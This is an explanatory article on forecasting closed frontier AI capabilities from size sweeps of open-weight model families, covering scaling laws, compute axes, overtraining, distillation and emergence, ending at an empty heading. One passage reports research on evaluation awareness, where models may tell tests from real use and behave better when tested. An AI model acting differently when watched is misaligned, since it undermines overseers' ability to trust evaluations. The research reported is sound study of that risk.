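# Forecasting closed frontier AI capabilities from open-weight model families

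## How a test on open models becomes a forecast about closed ones

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers often build a model in several sizes, and some publish them for anyone to download and run. An open-weight family is a set of these published models from one developer under one name, such as Meta's Llama 2, which has versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The most capable current models, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series, are closed frontier systems. Customers use them through a website or a programming interface, while the model itself stays on the company's machines.

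To predict when closed systems will acquire an ability, researchers often study an open model family first. They run the same test on every size of model in the family (a size sweep), fit a curve to the scores, and extend the curve to the scale closed developers work at. If this works, it gives warning of an ability before any system has it.

The method uses terms from model development. Parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a model's size is the number of parameters it has. Tokens are the words and word fragments that developers split text into. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which an algorithm adjusts the parameters over trillions of tokens so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. Loss measures the model's prediction error, so lower is better; perplexity is the same quantity on another scale. Training compute (C) is the number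 of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that pre-training takes, with C ≈ 6ND for a model with N parameters and D tokens. Post-training is everything the developer does to the model afterwards, such as instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.

A scaling law is a formula that relates loss, or another measure of error, to scale. *Universal scaling law* (2026) quotes one that Microsoft AI fitted to its own models: L(C) = 0.696 + 0.428 × (C/10²²)^−0.177. The formula gives a loss of 1.124 at 10²² FLOP and 0.981 at ten times that compute, and no amount of compute brings the loss below 0.696. Such laws describe pre-training. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. Forecasters mostly care about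 benchmark scores, which do depend on it.

### Why researchers test the open models

With an open-weight model, researchers know what they are testing. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) count a model as open-weight if its developer supplies the complete weights, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), a description of the architecture and enough code to compute the full probability distribution over outputs. They define a closed system as one that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. That procedure may involve several models, a web search, a calculator, filters and an undisclosed prompt, so researchers can't safely attribute a good score to the model alone. The system may also change without notice. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether models can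 recognize prime numbers, on which the results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 releases.

Testing a series of models that someone else has trained is also cheap, whereas few academic groups can afford to train their own series of increasing size. One study of 15 open models, discussed below, lists about 30 hours of work on Nvidia H200 processors.

The larger obstacle with closed models is that their developers disclose little about scale. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure and found training data and training compute among the most opaque topics. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though stricter criteria may explain some of the fall. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Amazon, Google, Midjourney,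 Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for basic information about the model, a category that includes its size.

Outsiders have only partial information about closed models. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) estimates the size of 21 closed models from the popular text they have memorised, but the method yields only lower bounds, which are above 400 billion parameters for the main Google and Anthropic models. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that most Claude models released that year had each used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and in many cases far less, as reported in 机器之心's Chinese news article *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). This gives only an upper bound. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's internal loss measurements, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's. But both companies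 plotted loss against time, and OpenAI measured its own on text from its own codebase, so outsiders can hardly plot an open family on the same chart. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, argues that the companies could publish the training compute of every model right away.

Open developers also withhold information about how they train their models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the full data recipe. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, whose open families researchers use heavily, averaged 30 out of 100 in the transparency index. Researchers can count the parameters of a downloaded model, but to estimate its training compute they also need the number of training tokens, for which they depend on what the developer chooses to report.

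### The inference in five steps

The path from a sweep to a forecast runs as follows.

1. Run the test on each size of the family.
2. Choose a scale axis, such as parameters or training compute.
3. Fit a curve and find where it crosses the capability threshold, the score at which the forecaster will say that a model has the ability.
4. Assume that the closed system lies on the same curve.
5. Turn that scale into a date.

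An invented example shows the assumptions behind each step. Suppose a developer releases a family called Heron in four sizes, all pre-trained on 5 trillion tokens, and a researcher tests them on repairing faulty programs. The researcher sets the threshold at 80%.

| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Score | Logit of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 6.0 × 10²² | 10% | −2.20 |
| 8 billion | 2.4 × 10²³ | 18% | −1.52 |
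| 32 billion | 9.6 × 10²³ | 25% | −1.10 |
| 128 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 41% | −0.36 |

The scores are only useful if the test measures the same ability at every model size. For example, Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, asked models to classify short texts. The 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 gave a readable answer on 60% of items, and the 3-billion version did so on 97.5%. Counting unreadable answers as wrong would have produced a curve that partly measured how well the models followed the answer format.

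The Heron researcher uses training compute as the axis. The choice hardly matters here, because every Heron model was trained on the same number of tokens, so compute rises in step with size. In general, the axis has to track whatever drives the ability, and the forecaster has to be able to place the closed system on it. Parameter count makes that placement difficult because it is among the hardest things to learn about a closed model, though it is the easiest to learn about an open one.

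Scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, so a straight line through them soon produces nonsense. The usual remedy is to convert each score p to its logit, ln(p/(1−p)), which turns an S-shaped curve into a straight line. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, describe this as a common way to extend scaling laws from loss to benchmarks. A least-squares fit to the Heron scores gives

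logit(p) ≈ −2.18 + 0.98 × log₁₀(C / 6×10²²).

The line reaches 80%, a logit of 1.39, at about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is about 67 times the compute of the largest Heron model. The forecast therefore depends on the line staying straight beyond that model for slightly more orders of magnitude than the four models cover.

Extrapolations of that length sometimes work. *Universal scaling law* uses a ladder of much smaller models to forecast the final loss of a Microsoft model with 2.8 trillion parameters to within 0.3%, across about 130 times the compute. The conditions were close to ideal, because a single developer trained the whole ladder to a matched recipe, the fit also used three early checkpoints of the large model itself, and loss is more predictable than performance on single tasks. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that some tasks improve steadily with scale while others level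 off or get worse.

The sweep covers only Heron, so it provides no evidence that a closed system would fall on Heron's line. Ruan and colleagues fit a separate slope and intercept for each family and warn that a fit holds only for that family's scaling strategy. Within a family, they found a tight relation between general capability and the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9), but families differed in how efficiently they turned compute into capability. A close fit to the Heron points therefore shows that Heron scales regularly, but not where a system with different data, different post-training and a set of hidden tools would fall.

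Estimating the date requires facts from outside the sweep. Suppose the researcher believes that the largest closed training run at the start of 2027 used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and that this figure grows fourfold a year. The closed frontier then reaches 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 14 months, around March 2028. This date is right only if the starting figure and growth rate are right, and the developer spends the compute on pre-training a model that it finishes. Such trends can break. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis from the evaluation organisation METR, found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. A forecast based on the older trend would have dated future loss levels much too late.

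Changing one assumption can move the Heron date by eight months or more, even if the scores stay the same. With a threshold of 70% instead of 80%, the crossing comes at 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the date is about April 2027, eleven months earlier. If better data and methods make each closed operation worth three of Heron's, the date is more than nine months earlier. If the largest closed run used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 5 × 10²⁵, the date is eight months later, and McCandlish's ceiling would be consistent with either figure. The numbers are invented, but errors of a factor of two or three in these quantities would not be surprising, and retesting the Heron models more carefully would not fix them.

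### Predicting a score, a date or a direction

The best open models usually trail the best closed ones, by about four months on average since January 2026 according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Closed systems as capable as the family's largest member therefore usually exist already, and a researcher can pay for access and run an ordinary benchmark on them. A sweep provides new information about the frontier only when the forecaster extrapolates beyond the largest open model, or when nobody has run the test on closed systems, perhaps because it requires access to their internals.

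Forecasters also use the curve for different purposes. Some want to predict the score of a system of a stated scale. That requires a correct slope, a correct intercept and the closed system's true position on the axis. The relevant evidence is a record of scores predicted from weaker models and then checked on stronger ones. Ruan and colleagues, for example, used only models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict how well GPT-4 would do on agent tasks, where a model acts over many steps. But GPT-4's training compute is not public, so they used its results on standard benchmarks instead, which means that someone had to test GPT-4 before they could make the prediction.

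Forecasting a date requires all of this plus a forecast of how fast the closed developers will scale up. The faster scale grows, the less a given error in scale shifts the date. An error of a factor of two shifts it by six months if scale grows fourfold a year, and by under four months if it grows tenfold. A rough curve can therefore give a tolerable date when growth is fast, provided the forecaster has the growth rate right.

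The most modest aim is to forecast direction, meaning only whether larger models will have more or less of some property. This requires no intercept, threshold or date. Such a forecast can still fail, as research on evaluation awareness shows. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use, and it matters because a model that can do so might behave better under test. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) studied 15 open models of 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They measured how well probes, which are simple statistical readouts of a model's internal activations, separated test prompts from ordinary ones. The separation grew with model size along a power law, which they presented as a way to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models. Because probes need internal activations,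 the researchers could not check the pattern on closed frontier systems, which they list as a limitation.

Manek then sampled two other families more densely. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, scores across the six sizes of Qwen 2.5 rose from 0.711 to 0.792, dropped to 0.690 at 7 billion parameters, then partly recovered. In Gemma 2, the score fell with each increase in size, from 0.756 to 0.660 to 0.586. These results don't directly contradict those of Chaudhary and colleagues, who used Gemma 3 and excluded Qwen because they suspected that test material had leaked into its training data. (Manek looked for memorisation of the test items in two ways and found no sign of it.) But a trend that rises in some families and falls in another gives no basis for predicting its direction in Claude or GPT.

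Manek also asked the models directly, without a probe. The smallest Gemma 2 model classified 77% of the items correctly and the largest 51%, which is about chance. Unlike the probe, this test needs only text input and output, so a researcher can run it on a closed model without extrapolating from open ones.

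## Choosing the scale axis: parameters, compute and how compute is spent

Every model in the invented Heron family was trained on 5 trillion tokens, so the number of tokens per parameter fell from 2,500 for the 2-billion-parameter model to 39 for the 128-billion-parameter one. The curve therefore mixes the effect of scale with the effect of a changing token-to-parameter ratio, and correcting for this can move the Heron date by more than a year.

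### Total and active parameters

Parameter count is the easiest axis to use because developers usually put it in the model's name. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) gave school mathematics problems in 15 languages to several open families and modelled the log-odds of a correct answer using the logarithm of model size, among other variables. They compared sizes within families to hold architecture, tokenizer and pre-training data fixed. Size mattered more than anything else they measured. A 32-billion-parameter model did about as well in Marathi as a 10-billion-parameter model did in English.

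Alibaba's Qwen3 is an obvious choice for such work. Its dense models come in six sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) describes them as particularly well suited to studying scaling laws. The size axis is probably good enough for comparing languages, because its flaws affect every language in much the same way. Those flaws do not cancel out when a forecaster extends the trend line past the largest model, so they can distort the forecast.

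These six models are dense, so they use all their parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces single blocks of its network with many parallel ones, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Its active parameter count is therefore much smaller than its total. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion parameters in total and 5.1 billion active, according to *Reflective Compositional Grounding for Natural-Language-to-SPARQL* (2026). The active count can also vary within a model. Raschka's *Percent Active Parameters per Token* lists DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion parameters in total, with 8 billion active while it reads a prompt and 16 billion while it writes the reply.

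A mixture-of-experts model usually does better than a dense model with the same number of active parameters and worse than a dense model with the same total, so neither number places it correctly on a curve fitted to dense models. Qwen3, for example, includes a dense model with 32 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 235 billion, of which 22 billion are active. If the models are plotted by active parameters and the mixture-of-experts model scores higher, performance appears to fall as size increases from 22 to 32 billion. If they are plotted by total parameters, the mixture-of-experts model is about seven times as large as the dense one, which makes the top of the curve look too flat.

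### Training compute and overtraining

Training compute, C ≈ 6ND, partly solves this problem. Here N is the number of active parameters, because the model uses only those to process each token, and D is the number of training tokens. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) gives 30.5 billion total and 3.3 billion active parameters for Qwen3-30B-A3B, and about 36 trillion training tokens for Qwen3. Training Qwen3-30B-A3B therefore took about 7.1 × 10²³ FLOP. The dense Qwen3-32B has nearly the same total number of parameters but took about ten times the compute.

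Two models with the same training compute can differ greatly, because a developer can spend compute on more parameters or on more tokens. The standard account of this trade-off comes from a 2022 DeepMind study by Hoffmann and colleagues, known as Chinchilla after the model they built. They trained over 400 models and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. The best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that this ratio holds under three different ways of counting parameters.

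Developers train small models on far more tokens per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio. A small model takes less compute to run, so the extra training is worthwhile if enough people use the model. *Bridging the Reasoning Gap in Vietnamese with Small Language Models* (2026) notes that Alibaba trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 36 trillion tokens. That is about 21,000 tokens per parameter, or about a thousand times the Chinchilla ratio. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 flagship as approximately compute-optimal and the smaller models as trained for much longer than is compute-optimal.

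The split between parameters and tokens affects benchmark scores as well as loss. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens. With the ratio of tokens to parameters held fixed, accuracy Q depended on compute C as −ln Q = A/C^α. To cover several ratios, they needed separate terms for parameters N and tokens D, −ln Q = A/N^α + B/D^β. On held-out runs, which had either more compute or the highest ratio, the second formula had an average error of 1.8 percentage points. That is encouraging, but the highest ratio they tried was 160 tokens per parameter, while Llama 3.1 8B was trained on about 1,900.

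### Converting raw compute into scaled compute

Forecasters correct for overtraining by converting each model's raw compute into scaled compute, the least compute that would reach the same predicted loss. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) used scaled compute to put 36 models from 11 architectures on one axis. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) used it when comparing forecasting methods on past models, but used release dates for its actual forecasts because the training compute of most frontier models is no longer public.

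The conversion starts from the Chinchilla loss formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that no amount of training removes. The second term is the penalty for too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for too few tokens. The part of the loss that training can reduce is l = L − E. The task is to find the N and D that give the same l with the smallest product ND.

At the optimum, a 1% increase in N must reduce the loss by as much as a 1% increase in D, since both cost the same. This gives

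αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

The two penalties also have to add up to l, so the first is lβ/(α+β) and the second is lα/(α+β). Solving for N and D:

N_opt = [A(α+β)/(lβ)]^(1/α)

D_opt = [B(α+β)/(lα)]^(1/β)

Scaled compute is C_opt = 6 × N_opt × D_opt. It is proportional to l raised to the power −(1/α + 1/β), so it expresses the predicted loss in FLOP. It contains no information about a model beyond N and D.

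Llama 3.1 shows how much correcting for the balance between parameters and training data can change a compute scale. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter model on about 15 trillion tokens and the 405-billion-parameter model on 15.6 trillion, using 7.2 × 10²³ and 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a 53-fold range. With the constants printed in the Chinchilla paper (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28), the smaller model has a reducible loss of 0.259. An optimally balanced model would reach that loss with 26 billion parameters and 2.3 trillion tokens, using 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, half of what Meta used. The same correction lowers the larger model's compute only to 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The range therefore widens to 92-fold, and a line between the two models' scores, plotted against log compute, becomes an eighth less steep.

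But those constants are wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a figure in the original paper and refitted the formula. The DeepMind team had averaged the errors over data points instead of summing them, which made the optimiser stop too early. They had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the paper, which is enough to bias the predictions. The original constants imply an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts the paper's other two methods and the Chinchilla model itself. The corrected constants (E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478, β = 0.3658) bring the optimum back to about 20.

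| Constants | 8B (FLOP) | 405B (FLOP) | Range | Change in slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw compute) | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 53-fold | – |
| 2022, as printed | 3.6 × 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 92-fold | −12% |
| 2022, unrounded | 2.9 × 10²³ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 124-fold | −18% |
| Corrected, 2024 | 1.3 × 10²³ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 272-fold | −29% |

With the corrected constants, the 8-billion-parameter model's scaled compute is less than a fifth of its raw compute, while the flagship's is almost unchanged. Meta reported scores of 48.3% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 73.3% for the flagship on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam across many subjects. The logit of the score rises by 0.63 for each tenfold increase in raw compute, but by only 0.44 for the same increase in scaled compute.

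The corrected constants are better but still uncertain. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) refits the Chinchilla data and gets a β of 0.459, which would widen the Llama range to about 400-fold. The data contain little information about heavy overtraining, since the Chinchilla runs stopped at 500 billion tokens and Llama's 15 trillion is 30 times that.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how loosely such data constrain the formula. They took four published sets of training runs, including Meta's for Llama 3, fitted the formula in the standard way, and then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. At 300 times the largest run, the fits' estimates of the compute needed for a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Some of this difference came from poor optimisation in the standard method. But on synthetic data, two fits that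 were both within 1% of the best possible still differed 75-fold. Scaled compute is therefore much less certain than the two significant figures in the table suggest, especially for the small models.

### How far the correction moves a forecast

When a developer trains every model size on the same very large number of tokens, the token penalty becomes small and almost all the remaining loss comes from the parameter term. Raw compute then grows in proportion to N, while scaled compute grows as N^(1+α/β), or N^1.95 with the corrected constants. The slope against scaled compute can therefore fall to about half the slope against raw compute.

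Qwen3 is close to this limit. Its models range from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, each trained on 36 trillion tokens, and their raw compute spans a factor of 55. Their scaled compute spans a factor of about 1,100 with the corrected constants and about 820 with the printed ones, so the slope falls by at least 40% with either set. The smallest model used 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, but its scaled compute is 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

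The same calculation can be done for Heron:

| Axis | Slope per tenfold | Compute at 80% (FLOP) | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | 0.98 | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | March 2028 |
| Scaled, 2022 constants as printed | 0.81 | 7.3 × 10²⁶ | December 2028 |
| Scaled, corrected constants | 0.68 | 1.8 × 10²⁷ | July 2029 |

The scores, the threshold and the assumed growth of closed training runs are the same in each row. All three lines fit the four points well, with R² between 0.98 and 0.99, so the researcher can't easily choose between the axes from the scores and has to rely on the loss formula. If the formula is roughly right, raw compute makes the curve too steep and the forecast too early.

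These dates assume that the closed developer balances parameters and tokens optimally, but it may not, because it also has to cover the cost of serving its models. This matters less than the overtraining of small open models, because loss changes slowly near the optimum. A closed model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 100 tokens per parameter would perform about as well as an optimally balanced model trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which delays the Heron date by two or three months.

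Scaled compute is harder to calculate for mixture-of-experts models, because the Chinchilla constants describe dense models and it is unclear which parameter count to use. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the active parameter count gives a scaled compute of 3.5 × 10²², and the total count gives 1.6 × 10²⁴, 44 times as much. The second figure is more than twice the compute Alibaba used, which should be impossible because scaled compute is meant to be a minimum. A forecaster using scaled compute should keep dense and mixture-of-experts models on separate curves, or find a loss formula fitted to mixture-of-experts models.

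### Small models that learn from large ones

Scaled compute corrects for one difference between small and large members of a family, but not for distillation, which usually has the opposite effect. A small model trained on a larger model's outputs gets some of the benefit of the larger model's training, but its own 6ND includes none of that compute, so it scores higher than its compute would predict. This raises the left end of the curve, flattens the slope and makes the forecast too late. Converting to scaled compute flattens the curve further, because the formula has no term for a teacher and moves the small models left without changing their scores.

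Distillation is common in the model families that researchers test across sizes. *Decomposing the Basic Abilities of Large Language Models* (2026) describes Qwen3's 4- and 8-billion-parameter models as distilled from larger teachers both off-policy, where the student trains on text the teacher has written, and on-policy, where the student writes text and the teacher corrects it. It also reports extensive distillation in Google's Gemma 2. Meta used its largest Llama 3.1 model to improve the smaller ones during post-training.

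| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Design | What matters for a sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8B, 70B, 405B | Dense | About 15 trillion tokens at 8B and 15.6 trillion at 405B; the flagship helped to train the others |
| Qwen3, dense | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B, 32B | Dense | About 36 trillion tokens; at least the 4B and 8B are distilled |
| Qwen3, sparse | 30B (3.3B active), 235B (22B active) | Mixture of experts | Only two sizes, which don't belong on the dense curve |
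| Gemma 2 | 2B, 9B, 27B | Dense | Distillation of the smaller models |
| gpt-oss | 20B, 120B (5.1B active) | Mixture of experts | Only two sizes, so any line fits perfectly |

Enevoldsen and colleagues control for architecture, tokenizer and pre-training data, but post-training varies among the models in Qwen3, one of the families they study.

How much a teacher helps depends on the test. *ReEfBench* (2026), which examines how models reason through logic problems, found that the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models wrote more reflection steps than their teacher on the easier problems. They had learned to imitate the form of long reasoning without its logic, and 14 billion parameters appeared to be the critical size. Distillation may therefore raise the small models' scores on an easy test, flattening the curve of score against parameter count, but do little for them on a hard one. In that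 case, the curve for the hard test will bend upwards around 14 billion parameters for reasons unrelated to the scale of a closed system.

The same training data can also help small models more than large ones. Meta tried adding the training questions of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, to the last phase of pre-training. The 8-billion-parameter model's results improved by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH, while the 405-billion-parameter model gained almost nothing. Meta left these questions out of the released models' training data. Had it included them, GSM8K scores would have risen much less with model size, even with every model trained on the same data.

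### Why the best open models make poor sweeps

A forecaster would ideally compare the sizes in a model family whose largest member is close to the frontier. Llama 3.1 was such a family. Its flagship was only 71 days behind the closed models when it came out in July 2024, by the measure in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). But the strongest open models of 2026 mostly come in one or two sizes.

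On 3 December 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index with 337 points, compared with 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that it has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 104 billion of them active. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announces a faster version of the model but no smaller one. Amazon's Ergo, the highest-scoring American open model at 323 points, has 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active.

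Successive versions of one model can't replace a range of model sizes. Kimi K2, K2.5, K2.6 and K2.7 Code all have a trillion parameters, with 32 billion active. K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more post-training, so the two have practically the same position on every axis in this section, but K3.1 Pro scored 61.2% on Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks, up from 55.95% for K3.

Xiaomi comes closer to offering a sweep of model sizes. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) ranked its MiMo V2.5 Pro joint first among open models in April, and Raschka (2026), in *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog*, lists two versions of its successor, V2.6, with 15 and 42 billion active parameters. But two sizes less than a factor of three apart give a forecaster very little to extrapolate from. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 covers a wider range, with a 27-billion-parameter dense model and a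 2.4-trillion-parameter model that, according to the investor Tunguz, Alibaba previewed in July. With no model in between, a forecaster could not check whether the trend is linear.

Researchers who want five or six comparable sizes therefore end up with something like the dense Qwen3 models, and have to extrapolate a long way even to reach closed systems that already exist. If a closed developer's largest run used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as in the Heron example, that is 7 times the raw compute of Qwen3-32B and, with the corrected constants, about 29 times its scaled compute.

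## Fitting the curve: which capabilities can be extrapolated

Plotted against raw compute, Heron's line reaches 80% at 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That figure depends partly on the choice of curve. Another common curve fits the same four points about as well but reaches 80% at ten times the compute.

### Fitting scores directly to compute

A direct fit predicts score from compute in one step. Examples are Heron's straight line in logits and the power law that Krajewski and colleagues use, −ln Q = A/C^α, where Q is accuracy and C is compute. Each has two adjustable constants and gives an S-shaped curve when plotted against log compute. For Heron, the power law's exponent α is about 0.22.

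| Curve | Score at ten times the largest Heron model's compute | Compute at 80% (FLOP) | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line in logits | 64% | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | March 2028 |
| Power law | 57% | 2.6 × 10²⁷ | November 2029 |

Both curves pass within three points of every Heron score. The curves diverge above the data because their tails differ. Ten times the compute divides the odds of failure by 2.7 on the logit line, but divides the failure rate by only 1.7 near the top of the power law. All four Heron scores are below 50%, so they help little in choosing between the curves.

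Krajewski and colleagues tested the power law by fitting it to training runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicting runs that used up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over 12 benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K. They also tried a curve with six constants that can change slope partway. It did better than the power law on six benchmarks and worse on six, with an average error of 2.5 points. Few open families have enough model sizes to fit six constants.

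### Fitting in two steps, through loss

The alternative is to fit loss as a function of compute, and then the score as a function of loss. Meta forecast Llama 3's scores this way, using the model's loss on the correct answers. The scaled-compute fits for Heron are a simple version of this method.

The case for forecasting scores from loss is that loss scales predictably and seems to determine the score. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models of 0.3 to 32 billion parameters on the same data and ran them on 12 test sets. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of their size or how many tokens they had seen. A forecaster can therefore fit one curve to models with different token-to-parameter ratios and to checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training).

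This only works while the data stay the same. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) compared models trained on two collections of text. When they measured loss on programming code instead of web pages, the ranking of the two collections on a question-answering test reversed. Krajewski and colleagues also argue that the errors of the two steps compound, so they prefer a direct fit.

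The two approaches also extrapolate differently. Under Microsoft AI's scaling law, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by two-thirds as much as the previous one. If the logit of a score is linear in loss, the logit's gains shrink at the same rate, and the score levels off as loss approaches its floor. If the logit is linear in log compute instead, it rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase.

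*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* isolated the second step, converting loss to accuracy, by giving a logistic curve the true future loss. The average error over 66 tasks was 3.56 percentage points. The error was about four times as large on model families unlike those used for the fit as on new runs of the same models, which suggests that a curve fitted to an open family may be less accurate for a closed system. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the curve's error was 3.6 points, only slightly better than the 3.9 points from always guessing the average score.

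The paper's own method is a small neural network that takes as input a model's past accuracies and its probabilities on individual tokens. The network's average error was 1.99 points. It cut the error from 4.0 points to 0.5 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but only from 6.5 to 5.3 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. However, the network predicts the rest of a training run from its first 20%. Outsiders never see that part of a closed run, so they can't use the network to forecast the frontier.

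### Why a score stays at chance and then rises

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They concluded that extrapolating from smaller models alone cannot predict such abilities. If so, testing an open-weight family at different sizes would not help forecast an ability that every model in the family lacks.

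Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attribute the jumps to scoring. If an answer counts as correct only when all L of its tokens are right, and the model gets each token right independently with probability q, its expected score is q^L. For a ten-token answer, raising q from 60% to 80% to 95% takes the score from 0.6% to 11% to 60%. The model improves steadily, but at the 0.6% level it will more often than not score zero on a test of 100 questions. If the loss per token falls as a power law in model size N, the score is exp(−L(c/N)^α), which has the same form as the direct power law above.

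"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether strict scoring makes gradual improvement look like a sudden jump, using GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. Counting the wrong tokens in each answer, instead of requiring the whole answer to be right, turned the jump into a gradual improvement. Keeping the strict scoring but adding test questions showed that small models that had seemed to score zero scored slightly above it. On BIG-Bench, a set of more than 200 language tasks, over 92% of the emergent abilities listed in an earlier survey appeared under just two strict scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice.

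Some jumps remain when the metric changes, though. Du and colleagues found that MMLU and GSM8K scores stayed at chance until training loss fell to about 2.2. The threshold on MMLU remained when they measured the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy. Scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar question format, improved from the start, so format can't be the whole explanation. They suspect that MMLU is harder. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues also found that the jumps on MMLU and CommonsenseQA persisted under a probability-based metric.

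Luck in training can produce a jump too. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models to add numbers, using hundreds of random seeds (a seed fixes a model's starting values and the order of its data). At many sizes the models split into a group that could add numbers longer than any in their training data and a group that mostly failed. The share of models that succeeded rose gradually with size, but someone who trained one model per size might see a smooth trend or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds.

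Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in Qwen2.5-0.5B after resetting its final layers 80 times and retraining it each time on a mixture with 10% MMLU questions. One group of models never learned the answer format and scored near zero, while the other scored at or above chance (25%). The groups remained distinct when they measured loss instead of accuracy. At 1.5 billion parameters, all the models learned the format. These conditions were artificial, but an ordinary size sweep has only one training run per size, so a jump or dip may be partly luck.

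The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some cases of emergence but not all. Even the cases it explains remain hard to forecast. Snell and colleagues point out that the outcome people care about may be all or nothing. A program with one wrong line may not run at all. The forecaster can fit a smooth measure, but converting it back to the all-or-nothing score magnifies errors. For a 100-token answer, a per-token accuracy q of 97%, 98% or 99% gives a score of 5%, 13% or 37%.

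### The trouble with multiple choice

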